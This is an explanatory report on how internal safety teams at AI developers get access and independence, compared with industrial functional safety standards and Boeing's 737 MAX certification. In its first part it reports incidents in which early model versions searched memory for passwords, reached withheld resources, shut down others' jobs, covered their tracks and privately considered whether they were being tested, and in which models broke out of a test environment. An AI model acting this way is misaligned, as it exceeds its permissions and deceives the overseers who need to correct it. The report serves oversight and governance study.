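# Access rights and independence of internal safety teams inside AI developers

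## What a safety team needs to see, and what independence means

Companies that build advanced AI models employ people to assess and limit the dangers those models pose. These employees test whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. They look for signs that it deceives its users or works around restrictions, and they advise on whether the company should train it further, let staff use it or release it. Together they make up the developer's safety function, which some developers keep in one department and others spread over several.

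How much a safety team can achieve depends on its access and independence. An access right is a standing entitlement to see or use something (a model, its training data, test results, a meeting) without asking the team under review for a favour. Independence is the degree to which an assessor's reporting line, pay, resources and job security do not depend on the people whose work they judge. Aircraft makers and banks faced problems with both long before AI developers did.

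### From training to launch

Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes the model's development in unusual detail. A system card is a developer's technical report on how it built, tested and released a model. Anthropic first trained the model on web text, other datasets and text generated by other models. Training produces weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, and whoever holds them can run, inspect and modify it. Further training turned the model into an assistant. Anthropic saved copies of the model, called checkpoints, at particular points in training, and kept a "helpful-only" version without safeguards.

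Before Mythos Preview, Anthropic's staff could use a checkpoint as soon as tests during training suggested it was ready. Early signs of Mythos Preview's abilities worried the company, so it first limited the model to a small group for 24 hours. During that time, specialists in alignment, interpretability and security ran about a dozen kinds of test in parallel, such as replaying a week of real coding requests from staff and trying to get the model to steal its own weights. They recommended going ahead, research leadership reviewed the recommendation, and internal deployment (use by the developer's own staff and systems) began on 24 February 2026.

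In the weeks that followed, Anthropic recorded a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all of them with early versions. Some versions searched computer memory for passwords and reached resources the company had deliberately withheld. One shut down colleagues' test jobs along with the job it was told to end. Anthropic changed the training several times in response. Because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws, the company released it only to a few partners for defensive security work.

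A path like this gives a safety function several places to look and several places to act.

| Stage | Where it could look | Where it could act |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Data, training logs, successive checkpoints | Change the data or method; pause the run |
| Before internal deployment | The first usable checkpoint, in a closed test group | Hold the model back from staff and internal systems |
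| Internal deployment | Records of the model's work for staff; monitoring alerts | Narrow its permissions; withdraw it; send it back for training |
| Launch decision | The final version, its safeguards, all test results | Require more safeguards; limit the customers; refuse release |
| After launch | Misuse reports, incidents, new attack methods | Tighten safeguards; recall the model |

A safety team that gets involved only at the launch decision misses risks that arise earlier. Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), an organisation that tests models for dangerous abilities, described these risks in January 2025 in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*. Thieves can steal the weights, employees can secretly misuse a model, and a model can act against its developer's intentions during training or internal use. METR called for developers, at a minimum, to test for dangerous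 capabilities before widespread internal use. According to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026), developers run their most advanced models internally for weeks or months before a possible release.

### The kinds of access

Most of the writing on access concerns outside evaluators, but its categories fit employees just as well. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) gives the usual categories. With black-box access, an assessor sends inputs and reads outputs. Grey-box access adds limited internal information, white-box access gives full access to the system, and "outside-the-box" access provides context about it. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sets out what each level reveals and what it puts at risk.

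Black-box access, which means querying the finished model, is the least demanding form of access. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that it is the necessary minimum because it yields concrete evidence about the system people will use, but warns that overly broad access brings risks of its own. However, a finished model refuses many dangerous requests, and a refusal does not show whether the model lacks the ability to comply. Testers can also try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs.

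Refusals can hide what a model is able to do, and testing a helpful-only version avoids this problem. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5 on running covert influence campaigns and reported the results in its July 2026 system card. The finished model refused, while the helpful-only version attempted the tasks but fell well short of what an autonomous operation would need. Only the second result is evidence of the model's capability, which is what matters if someone later finds a way around the refusals.

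Fine-tuning, which means training the model a little further on data the assessor chooses, can reveal abilities that prompting does not, and so gives a better upper bound on what the model could do. Access to activations, the numbers passing through the network as it works, lets an assessor compare what a model writes with what it computes. In the Mythos Preview incidents, Anthropic found internal features associated with concealment and with avoiding suspicion, even where the model's written reasoning left its intent unclear. The same methods suggested that, in about 29% of transcripts from the main behavioural test suite, the model privately considered whether it was being tested, which nobody could have learned from its outputs.

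Training data show what a model could have learned, including hazardous material that the filters missed. Training logs show behaviours as they develop. Anthropic's monitoring during training detected milder versions of the later misbehaviour, though the company could not tell how they would carry over to real use. Earlier checkpoints let an assessor find the stage at which a behaviour appeared and practise running tests before the final assessment. In its retrospective, Anthropic wished it had tried its 24-hour tests on an earlier checkpoint to fix their faults.

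Other people's evaluation results matter because each team has blind spots. How much a team can learn from those results depends heavily on how they are disclosed. Charnock and colleagues place a bare assurance at the weak end, such as OpenAI telling METR that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. They place full reports and transcripts at the strong end, since these let a reader see whether a low score reflects a harmless model or a weak test.

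A seat in the launch decision lets a safety team take part in the discussion. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes the options if the risk remains unacceptable: adding safeguards, halting deployment, or recalling a model already on the market. An assessor who is present can object when someone misreads a result, rather than finding out afterwards how the others understood a written report.

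The fullest access proposed for outside evaluators is called "employee-like access". *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) divides it into access to infrastructure, staff and documents. The paper proposes that evaluators have the same access as employees who do similar risk assessments, and that by default they get whatever they request unless the developer gives them a specific reason for refusing. This default would also serve internal teams well, but parity with employees gives evaluators only as much access as the company's own assessors have.

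### Why time and volume matter

If a model misbehaves with probability p on each run, independently of the other runs, the chance of seeing at least one instance in n runs is 1 − (1 − p)^n. For a behaviour that occurs once in 1,000 runs, 1,000 runs give only a 63% chance of seeing it, and a 95% chance requires about 3,000. As a rule of thumb, a 95% chance requires 3/p runs.

If a team completes and reviews 150 long tasks per working day (an illustrative pace), it gets through 3,000 runs in twenty working days and has the 95% chance. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats that period as appropriate for most outside evaluations. In one week, the team gets through 750 runs and has a 53% chance; in one day, it gets through 150 runs and has a 14% chance. Outside evaluators of two Claude models in 2025 had about a week.

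Cutting testing time weakens a clean result in the same proportion. After n runs without an instance, a tester can say with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 3/n. At this pace, that limit is 1 in 1,000 after twenty clean days, 1 in 250 after one clean week, and 1 in 50 after one clean day.

Some behaviour is far rarer than that. Anthropic's monitoring found clear cases of early Mythos Preview versions covering their tracks in fewer than one in a million transcripts from its coding tool. At a rate of one in a million, a team that checked 100,000 transcripts would have less than a 10% chance of finding even one case. Testers respond by building situations in which the behaviour is more likely, but they must first guess which situations those are.

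The formula also assumes that the tester recognises every instance and that the tests resemble real use. If reviewers notice only half the instances, the number of runs needed doubles. If the tests do not resemble real use, extra runs may not help. Anthropic's 24-hour review had problems of this kind and also ran too few tests. Its automated tester could not convincingly imitate very long working sessions, the small test group could not supply the variety of ordinary use, and the short window led reviewers to focus on the most blatant failures. The review missed the most worrying behaviour, which appeared later during monitored internal use. Anthropic's system card for a later model, Mythos 5.1, again credits internal monitoring with catching rare workarounds of safety controls. Access to records of internal use is therefore as valuable to a safety team as a longer test.

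Deeper access can partly substitute for testing time. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) treat each query i as having its own probability of failure, p_i, so the chance of at least one failure is 1 minus the product of all the terms (1 − p_i). They estimate p_i for each test query, mostly by reading the probabilities the model assigns to its possible outputs, and extrapolate from the riskiest queries to much larger numbers of queries. Forecasts from 900 queries came within a factor of ten of the true risk at 90,000 queries in 86% of the misuse cases. The method is useful, if rough, but it needs either output probabilities, which black-box access does not provide, or a great deal of repeated sampling. It also requires test queries that resemble the real ones.

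### The parts of independence

A company can grant some parts of independence and withhold others. The most visible part is the reporting line. A head of safety who answers to the executive in charge of shipping the model has to bring bad news to the person with the most reason to dislike it. The influence of pay and promotion is less visible. If bonuses depend on launch dates, or product managers decide promotions, an assessor who delays a launch risks losing a bonus or promotion.

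A safety team needs control of its budget and computing power because rare behaviour takes many runs to detect. A team that needs 3,000 runs and has to plead for enough computing power to do 750 has lost its independence, even though an organisation chart would not show it. Protection from dismissal matters most to people who have already objected once. A route to the board of directors lets an assessor bypass an executive who will not listen, but it achieves little if that executive edits what the board reads. For outside evaluators, Charnock and colleagues describe levels of escalation that range from no procedure, through a senior safety employee and the board, to a government body.

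Many large companies arrange these roles in "three lines". *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) describes the Institute of Internal Auditors' 2020 version of this model and how it could apply to AI developers. The first line makes the product and manages its risks. The second line provides expertise on risk and monitors and challenges the first, but is still part of management. The third line is internal audit, which checks the other two and reports to the governing body, usually the board. At an AI developer, a researcher who trains a model to refuse dangerous requests does first-line work, and a colleague who tests whether the training succeeded does second-line work. If both report to the same manager, who has a launch target, the second line has little independence from the first.

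According to critics cited by Schuett, second-line staff are often too close to the people who seek profit and adopt their appetite for risk. They may also lack the skill to challenge the first line, or not realise that they see only what it chooses to show them. This last problem is more about access than organisation, because a separate reporting line does not help a reviewer who sees only data the first line has selected. The evidence that the model works is also thin. In a 2015 survey, three-quarters of the internal auditors who knew the model said their organisations followed it, but Schuett found no high-quality study of whether it reduces risk. Some studies do support internal audit by itself. One surveyed 37 heads of audit at multinational companies in Germany and measured how much managers thought risk had fallen.

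### Advising, approving and stopping

A decision-maker may go ahead regardless of an adviser's opinion, but not without an approver's signature. So if the assessor is unsure or late, a launch can proceed without an adviser's answer but must wait for an approver's. Approval works only at gates, so between them a safety function needs stop authority, the power to halt a test, a training run, internal use or a release already under way.

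In the Mythos Preview review, agentic internal use was blocked by default. The testers made a recommendation, but research leadership decided whether to lift the block.

Written policies often blur these roles. Developers publish safety frameworks, which tie levels of dangerous capability to required safeguards. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared twelve of them and found conditions for halting deployment in nine, conditions for halting development in eight, and some form of accountability in all twelve. But a condition for halting is a promise by the company, and its effect depends heavily on who judges whether the condition has been met. If the executives who want the launch make that judgment, the safety team still only advises.

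### Guarding the weights

The deeper kinds of access create a security problem. A closed model can cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, and thieves who copied its weights could run it without the developer's safeguards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists no confirmed public case of such a theft as of December 2025, but judges that security varies across the industry and may not withstand sophisticated attackers. The obvious defence is to give fewer people access to the weights, but fine-tuning, reading activations and comparing checkpoints all bring safety staff close to them.

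*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) describes the usual controls at a modelled laboratory. Several people must agree before anyone reaches the most sensitive assets, work computers run only approved programs, and employees' devices can send out only a limited amount of data. Each of these controls slows thieves but can also slow an assessor who has a week to finish.

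Miles Brundage, in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, accepts that restricting access makes it harder for some employees to contribute, but says that almost all uses of a model, including research, need no direct contact with the weights. The weights of a large model run to terabytes, so a cap on outgoing data can keep them in the data centre while staff query and even fine-tune the model through a controlled interface. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (2025) calls the strongest version of this "de facto white-box" access, in which an assessor can run any process on a model without copying its parameters. Such an interface would resolve most of the conflict between security and access, provided that someone builds it before the safety team needs it and that the team under review does not control who may log in.

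Access is harder to settle in an emergency. In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that models had broken out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI deactivated one of those models, an internal research prototype, encrypted it and restricted researchers' access to it. This made sense as containment, but nobody can question a locked model about what it did. Charnock and colleagues report that the outside investigators who came to OpenAI's offices could not query the model involved.

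### What counts as evidence

Published policies are good evidence of what a company has promised, including who is supposed to decide, but poor evidence of what it does. They rarely show whether the decision-maker has ever said no. Companies also revise their policies, so the date of the version matters.

System cards are first-hand and often specific, but the developer chooses what goes in. Embarrassing statements, such as Anthropic's admission that its own review missed the worst behaviour, deserve more trust than flattering ones. An omission proves little either way. Outsiders can at least compare the cards. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from a centre at the Norwegian research institute Simula, compares cards from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google and judges how transparent and verifiable they are, without testing the models. Outsiders can see least about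 internal deployment. Rules in California and the EU call for some reporting on it, but according to *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026), they do not specify what developers must make public.

Leaked documents can reveal what a company never meant to publish, such as a warning and the reply to it. But the leaker chooses which documents to release, and the meeting where the decision was made may have left no record. Testimony from current and former employees is often the only source on how a decision felt to people inside the company, who had lost access to what, and who feared for their job. A witness may have a grievance or a financial stake, and saw only part of the company. Witnesses under oath can be punished for lying, but that doesn't prevent honest mistakes of memory. An account is fairly reliable when a leak and a witness independently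 agree, or when the company confirms the facts and disputes only their meaning.

Outside reviews should be the best evidence, but so far they have been narrow. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) observe in *Frontier AI Auditing* that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of any review that draws on private information. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its AI agents and found several previously unknown weaknesses. This was the first review of a developer's internal systems by an evaluator working inside the company. At OpenAI, METR and the research group Redwood Research had six days onsite for the Hugging Face investigation and needed to hand much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. Brundage and colleagues sort audits into four levels of assurance, and an auditor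 could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest. They put the best practice of early 2026 at the lowest level, where the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides.

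## Functional safety assessors: independence that rises with the danger

Functional safety covers automatic systems, such as those in factories, trains and cars, that detect a dangerous situation and act to end it. A functional safety assessor is the person or body that judges whether such a system is good enough. Engineering standards require the assessor to be more independent of the people who did the work when the possible accident is worse.

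### A valve that has to close

*Functional Safety* (Lundteigen, 2026), a Norwegian university text, uses the example of a chemical reactor whose pressure can climb too high. A sensor measures the pressure, and a safety controller closes a valve when the reading passes a limit. The plant's ordinary controls keep the pressure in range most of the time, so the valve may not be needed for a year or more, and a fault in it can go unnoticed all that time.

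The important measure is therefore the probability of failure on demand, which is the chance that the sensor, controller or valve fails when needed. Multiplying it by the number of demands per year gives the expected number of dangerous events per year. In Lundteigen's example, one demand a year and a failure probability of 0.005 lead to one dangerous event every 200 years on average. A company that would accept only one every 2,000 years needs a failure probability of 0.0005.

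Nobody can confirm a figure that small by watching for failures. By the 3/p rule, the company would need about 6,000 demands without a failure to be 95% confident that the probability is below 0.0005, which would take 6,000 years at one demand a year. Engineers instead calculate the figure from failure data on the parts. The calculation misses many design mistakes, such as an error in the controller's program, so the standards also prescribe design methods, software tools and documentation. These rules become stricter as the required reliability rises. Someone then has to judge from all this evidence whether the system is safe.

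The 61508 Association's *Functional Safety Assessments* (2019), guidance from a British industry group, distinguishes that judgement from audit and validation. An audit establishes whether people followed the safety procedures, and validation shows that the finished system meets its written requirements. An assessor uses the results of both, but also has to decide whether the requirements were right. For example, if the specification requires a valve to close within ten seconds of the pressure reaching 40 bar, validation can show that it does, but the assessor has to decide whether ten seconds is fast enough to prevent the reactor from bursting.

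### Person, department, organisation

The general standard for these systems is IEC 61508, which the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) first published in 1998. It sorts safety functions into four safety integrity levels (SILs), and clause 8 of its first part bases the assessor's required independence on those levels. Yokogawa, which makes industrial control systems, quotes the clause's independence table on its page *Functional Safety Assessments*, using the 2010 edition, which is still current. The version here adds the failure probabilities for systems that are called on less than once a year.

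| Level | Allowed probability of failure on demand | Minimum assessor | Assessor for new or complex designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | Independent person | Independent person |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | Independent person | Independent department |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | Independent department | Independent organisation |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | Independent organisation | Independent organisation |

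An independent person took no part in the work under assessment and has no direct responsibility for it. An independent department is separate from the departments that did the work. An independent organisation is separate from the developing organisation in management and other resources. With a failure probability of 0.005, the reactor valve falls under SIL 2, and an uninvolved colleague from the same department could assess it if the design is familiar. At 0.0005 it falls under SIL 3, and the assessor has to come from another department at least.

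When engineers first analyse the hazards of a plant, no SIL exists yet, so the standard has a parallel table based on the worst consequence, from minor injury to a very large number of deaths. The steps from person to department to organisation are the same.

A note to the clause lets a company use its own staff as the "independent organisation" if they are skilled in this work and separate from the main development in management and resources. An internal safety team can therefore meet even the SIL 4 requirement, but not if it shares a manager or a budget with the developers.

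A company can also hire an outside assessor. Intertek (2026), a testing company, offers to act as the independent organisation for systems at SIL 3 and above.

The February 2025 draft of the standard's third edition, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), adds a binding annex that sets minimum levels of independence for verification and validation as well as for audit and assessment. Voting on the text closed on 13 November 2026, according to IEC (2026). The 61508 Association's *What is IEC 61508?* gives early 2027 as the release date.

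### What the assessor may see and conclude

Clause 8 gives the assessor access to everyone involved in the safety work and to all relevant information and equipment, including hardware and software. An assessor can therefore question the programmer who wrote the valve's logic without needing the project manager's permission. Assessors must also be competent as well as independent, and must consider the work and results of every phase, according to IEC's summary, which Omron's *What Is Functional Safety Assessment?* reproduces.

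At the end, the assessor recommends acceptance, acceptance with conditions, or rejection. The 61508 Association describes the assessment as feedback for senior management, who remain responsible for the plant and for what they do with the recommendation.

Chemical plants and similar sites follow a related standard, IEC 61511, which provides for up to five assessments over a system's life. Lundteigen describes the two during design as optional but often recommended, because critical design errors can be expensive to correct later. The assessment just before start-up and the repeat assessments during operation, perhaps every five years, are compulsory. A final assessment covers dismantling.

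### Independence in car development

Carmakers use ISO 26262, an adaptation of IEC 61508 for the electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles. Its second part, ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), covers management. The standard has four automotive safety integrity levels (ASILs), from A to D, the most demanding. Hazards below ASIL A need only ordinary quality management.

ISO (2018) sets out four levels of independence for safety reviewers. At I0 a review is only recommended, but the reviewer must not be the author of the work. At I1 the review is compulsory, and the same rule applies. At I2 the reviewer must belong to a different team and report to a different direct superior. At I3 the reviewer must be independent in management, resources and release authority from the department that did the work.

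| What is under review | ASIL A | ASIL B | ASIL C | ASIL D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard analysis and risk assessment | I3 | I3 | I3 | I3 |
| Safety plan, safety concepts, safety case | I1 | I1 | I2 | I3 |
| Integration and test strategy | I0 | I1 | I2 | I2 |
| Whole system (functional safety assessment) | No requirement | I0 | I2 | I3 |

ISO says these levels are meant to ensure an unbiased view and avoid conflicts of interest, but it doesn't explain why I3 requires independence in management, resources and release authority. Separate management and resources presumably keep the project from punishing a bad review or cutting its funding. Release authority presumably matters because someone who has to release the product by a certain date would be judging the evidence for their own decision.

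I3 separates the reviewer from the department, but both may still answer to a chief executive who wants to meet a launch date. The binding clauses don't protect the reviewer from dismissal. An annex lists signs of a poor safety culture, including bonuses that favour schedule over safety, managers who "stack the deck" when they form review groups, and dissent that counts against people in performance reviews. But the annex is guidance, and a company can comply with the standard without following it.

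The access rules are stronger. The assessor decides how widely and deeply to look, what information the project must provide and which people must be available. Developers must also support the assessor and give access to their tools. If developers find a safety problem and leave it open, they should tell the assessor, among others. Schuett's critics complained of second-line reviewers who see only what the first line chooses to show them. Under these clauses, developers no longer have that choice, at least on paper.

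Assessors may also use assistants who are less independent than they are. An assistant can come from the development team, provided they don't review their own work, and the assessor has to consider whether the assistant's input is biased. This eases a problem familiar from AI developers, where the people who best understand a system are often those who built it.

### A braking system from hazard to release

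For a car with electronic brakes and no mechanical link between the pedal and the wheels, engineers first list what could go wrong and in which situations. They rate each hazardous event on severity (S1 to S3), exposure (E1 to E4) and controllability (C1 to C3). If the brakes fail on a motorway, people may die, so severity is S3. Many cars spend a good part of their time on fast roads, so exposure is E4. Most drivers could do little about the failure, so controllability is C3. The highest rating on all three scales gives ASIL D.

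Lowering the rating by one step on any scale gives ASIL C. Suppose an engineer argues that most drivers could stop safely with the parking brake, and lowers the controllability rating to C2. The braking system then needs an assessor from a different team instead of one from outside the department. The engineers' own rating determines how independent their assessor must be, which is presumably why the hazard analysis needs an I3 review at every level, even where the engineers conclude that no ASIL applies. The I3 reviewer checks whether the engineers considered the right driving situations, whether the ratings are sound and whether the safety goals cover every hazard on the list.

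The goal that the car must slow when the driver presses the brake pedal now carries ASIL D, and so do the requirements that follow from it, unless the engineers split a requirement between redundant parts. The carmaker should plan the assessment no later than the start of system design. It appoints an I3 assessor, perhaps from a central safety department or an outside firm, who follows the project as it develops.

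Suppose the engineers choose two separate brake circuits, either of which can stop the car. Their reliability calculation assumes that the circuits fail independently. The assessor reviews the analysis of shared causes of failure and finds that both circuits draw power through one connector. If it came loose, both would fail, so the calculation is wrong by a wide margin.

The assessor also examines the hardware, including the estimated chance that random faults violate the safety goal, and then the software and test results. The brake unit's supplier has its own assessment done and passes the report to the carmaker. The carmaker's assessor considers the report but must judge the brakes as installed in the finished car, because a unit that is safe on a test bench may not be safe with another company's power supply.

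If the connector problem is unresolved, the assessor could recommend rejection, and the carmaker would then have to correct the fault and have the assessment repeated. If the rest of the design is sound and a second connector would fix the fault, the assessor could instead recommend conditional acceptance and write the condition into the report. The carmaker must still make the correction, but the clause sets no deadline, so people could disagree about whether production may start first.

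Someone other than the assessor makes and signs the release decision. That person needs the assessor's report and the safety case, the written argument that the system is safe, and may approve production only if the evidence justifies confidence in both the design and the work behind it. The assessor cannot halt the project, but the carmaker cannot release the brakes in compliance with the standard until the assessor has reported, so the role falls between adviser and approver. If engineers later change the brake software, reviewers must repeat or supplement the relevant reviews.

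Customers do much of the enforcing. Most carmakers' contracts with electronics suppliers explicitly require compliance with ISO 26262, according to the *Best Practice Guideline* from ZVEI, the German electronics industry association. Under these contracts, a supplier that skips the assessment is in breach. ZVEI also warns that compliance is a minimum and does not by itself make a product safe.

### Do independent assessors find more?

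The evidence behind the tables is much thinner than their detail suggests. IEC's 2025 draft bases its rules against design mistakes on "experience and judgement" from industry. There seems to be no controlled study of whether an outside organisation finds more faults in a SIL 3 system than another department would. Accident records can't easily settle the question either, because companies that hire demanding assessors are probably careful in other ways too.

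The best related evidence comes from pollution audits. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay their own auditors, who tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. In a two-year experiment there, published in 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues assigned auditors to a random group of factories, paid the auditors from a common pool and had some of their readings checked. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories cut their pollution. The experiment is good evidence that appointment, pay and checking matter in combination. It applies imperfectly to functional safety, because a smoke measurement is much easier to repeat than a judgement about software.

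The company that needs a functional safety assessment usually arranges and pays for it, as in the system that went wrong in Gujarat. The assessor may be an employee or a firm like Intertek, which has a financial interest in being hired again. Boeing's certification engineers and bank risk officers were in a similar position.

Critics also object that assessors paid in this way check documents instead of systems. Lundteigen's account of normal practice gives the objection some support. One or two people prepare for a few days, then spend a day or two on site. They work from a checklist, read samples of the main documents and interview staff, and they could complete these steps properly without seeing the valve close.

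Defenders can reply that other people have already tested the valve during validation, and that the assessor has to examine how the validation was done and what it found. Many accidents also begin with errors in documents. Britain's Health and Safety Executive attributed about 44% of 34 incidents involving control systems to faulty specifications. A system that meets a faulty specification will pass tests against it, so a careful reader may find an error that those tests would miss.

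That is a good argument for reading the specification, but a weaker one for reading a sample of it in two days. The standards give assessors the right to look much further, but neither sets a minimum number of days. Whether assessors look further depends on how much time the client pays for and how willing they are to annoy the client.

### Where the scheme needs a fixed specification

Much of functional safety assessment assumes that engineers can list the hazards, specify what the system must do about each one, and keep the system unchanged while someone assesses it. This suits a brake, which has one job and a limited number of ways to fail. The developer of a general-purpose AI model cannot list its hazards in this way or predict what every user will ask of it, so "failure on demand" has no clear meaning and nobody can calculate a safety integrity level (SIL). Some hazards become visible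 only in use, as Anthropic found when the most worrying behaviour of Mythos Preview appeared after its 24-hour review.

The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 does not permit AI in safety functions at all, according to Lundteigen, who gives several reasons. The specification of a trained system is implicit in its training data, so an assessor has no complete written specification to check. Reviewers cannot read through the system as they would ordinary program code. It is too complex to verify fully, and it may behave unpredictably if the training data were incomplete. These objections concern AI that performs a safety function, such as closing a valve, but an assessor of a large language model would face the same problems.

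ISO 26262 also covers only hazards that arise when a system malfunctions, and leaves out how well the system performs when it works as intended. A model that gives a user correct instructions for growing a pathogen may not be malfunctioning in any ordinary sense. The danger comes from the model's competence and the user's purpose. IEC's draft requires engineers to consider malicious acts in the hazard analysis, but refers them to security standards for most of what to do next.

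Frequent change is a more practical difficulty. When a car's design changes, reviewers have to repeat or supplement their work, which is manageable when changes are few and well documented. An AI developer may produce a new checkpoint every few days, and even a small amount of further training can alter behaviour it wasn't meant to affect.

The independence levels, the access clause and the verdicts depend much less on a fixed specification. An AI developer could require an I3 assessor for any model that might contribute to mass casualties, without having to calculate a failure probability first. IEC's parallel table is similarly based on the worst consequence. The developer could also let that assessor decide which checkpoints, logs and people to examine. The verdict would rest on weaker evidence than a verdict on brakes, and "accept with conditions" would probably become the usual verdict.

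### Machine learning in the new standards

Standards bodies have begun to accept machine learning, with restrictions. A 2024 technical report from ISO and IEC, TR 5469, sorts AI technology into three classes. Engineers can develop and review class I technology using existing functional safety standards. Class II technology does not fully meet those standards, but additional methods can make up for the shortfall. For class III, no known set of methods is enough.

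IEC's draft third edition builds on this division. The draft applies on its own to class I software, and with extra requirements from a companion specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440, to class II software. Assessors of software in these two classes would presumably work under the same independence tables as other assessors. For class III, the draft applies safety integrity levels only to the hardware that runs the software. ISO published a separate specification for AI in cars, ISO/PAS 8800, in December 2024.

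All of these documents deal mainly with AI as a component of a product, such as a neural network that recognises a pedestrian and applies the brakes. Engineers still start from a known hazard and ask whether the network reduces it enough. None of the documents sets a level of independence for people who assess a general-purpose model whose abilities are the hazard.

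## Boeing's in-house certification engineers

Functional safety standards let a company's own staff assess its products if they are independent enough of the developers. US aviation law goes further and lets a company's staff do this on the government's behalf. Boeing employs and manages more than 1,000 people who judge whether its aircraft meet federal safety rules and sign approvals for the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). They are the closest well-documented precedent for safety reviewers at AI developers, although those reviewers do not act for a regulator.

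### How the delegation works

Before airlines can fly a new aircraft design, the manufacturer must show that it complies with the safety rules, and the FAA must find that it does. For decades the FAA has let qualified engineers in industry make many of these findings. It used to appoint them individually, and each had a contact at the FAA, even if a manufacturer paid their salary. A former Boeing engineer told *The Seattle Times* that people in this role knew they would lose their livelihood if they didn't decide as the FAA would.

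In 2005 the FAA created Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), which authorises a company instead of individuals. Boeing has held an authorisation since 2009 and appoints and manages the members of its own ODA unit. The fullest account of how this worked on the 737 MAX is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The committee's Democratic staff wrote it and judged both Boeing and the FAA harshly, but they drew on about 600,000 pages of records and two dozen official interviews.

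Under the new scheme, Boeing managers and advisers acted as intermediaries between unit members and the FAA's engineers, partly to keep the FAA from receiving too many questions. An international review team that the FAA commissioned after the crashes found that members could contact the agency directly only to clarify technical points about compliance. The team believed this prevented members from raising concerns freely.

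### Why the FAA delegates

The FAA delegates certification work to Boeing because it does not have enough staff to review new Boeing designs fully (Stars and Stripes, 2021), and because the people who understand a flight-control computer best usually work for the company that designed it. Regulators in other countries delegate for the same reasons. In 2018, four American manufacturers approved about 94% of the certification activities for their own aircraft.

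Defenders of delegation can also point to the safety record of US airlines, which flew roughly ten million flights a year from 2010 to 2018 and had one passenger death in total. This is strong evidence that delegation is compatible with very safe flying. It is weaker evidence about new designs, because most of those flights were on aircraft types that had been in service for years.

The FAA meant to delegate well-understood, low-risk work and handle anything new or safety-critical itself. In 2013, it delegated 28 of the 87 certification tasks on the 737 MAX to Boeing. By November 2016, four months before it approved the aircraft, it had delegated 79 of 91. The FAA office that oversaw Boeing had 24 engineers, six of them senior, for about 1,500 unit members, or more than 60 members per engineer. The engineers also had their own certification work.

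### The software and the crashes

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which made it less stable in some manoeuvres. Boeing compensated with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. MCAS relied on only one of the plane's two sensors that measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If that sensor gave a false reading, MCAS could push the nose down in normal flight, and again after the pilots had corrected it.

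Boeing designed MCAS for rare high-speed manoeuvres. In 2016 it extended the software to low speeds and let it move the stabiliser about four times as far in one activation. Key FAA certification engineers later told the Transportation Department's inspector general that they had not known of this change. The FAA had at first kept responsibility for reviewing the MCAS safety documents, but then delegated that review to Boeing as well. Boeing did not classify MCAS as critical to safety, a classification that would have drawn closer attention from the FAA.

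On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor on Lion Air flight 610 triggered MCAS more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, MCAS forced down Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in the same way, killing 157. Most pilots had not known the system existed.

### What the unit knew

Members of the unit had learned of several of the problems years earlier. In 2012, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond to an unexpected MCAS activation and called the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumes that pilots respond within four seconds. No rule required unit members to tell the FAA about the test. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, four of them knew of it, and there is no evidence that any of them told the agency.

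In 2013, a unit member agreed to a plan to describe MCAS outside the company as an addition to an existing system. According to the record of the discussion, the reason was that presenting it as a new function might bring "a greater certification and training impact". Boeing responded in 2020 that the meeting's participants had decided to keep the name MCAS, but the same record shows that the name was for internal use.

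In 2016, a unit member asked whether pilots could cope if MCAS activated repeatedly. Boeing staff concluded that the behaviour broke no requirement and made minor adjustments. Someone in the unit also asked what effect false sensor readings would have, and colleagues largely dismissed the question. Neither concern reached the FAA, and both crashes involved repeated activation after a false reading. In 2017, another member knew that Boeing was delivering aircraft whose required warning of disagreement between the two sensors did not work, but did not tell the FAA.

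The FAA also faced barriers outside the unit. In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA's pilot-training group about MCAS. A jury acquitted one of the pilots of fraud the following year.

The committee argues that the FAA might have decided differently if it had known all this. That is plausible, especially for the simulator result, because Boeing was counting on pilots to react quickly if MCAS malfunctioned. But the FAA might have heard the warnings and done little. Its managers had overruled their own specialists in Boeing's favour on the MAX's rudder cables and on lightning protection for the 787. In a survey of the FAA's safety staff in 2019 and 2020, 56% of respondents in the aircraft certification branch believed that outside pressure interfered with safety decisions. Only a quarter of the safety staff replied,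 so the true share could be quite different.

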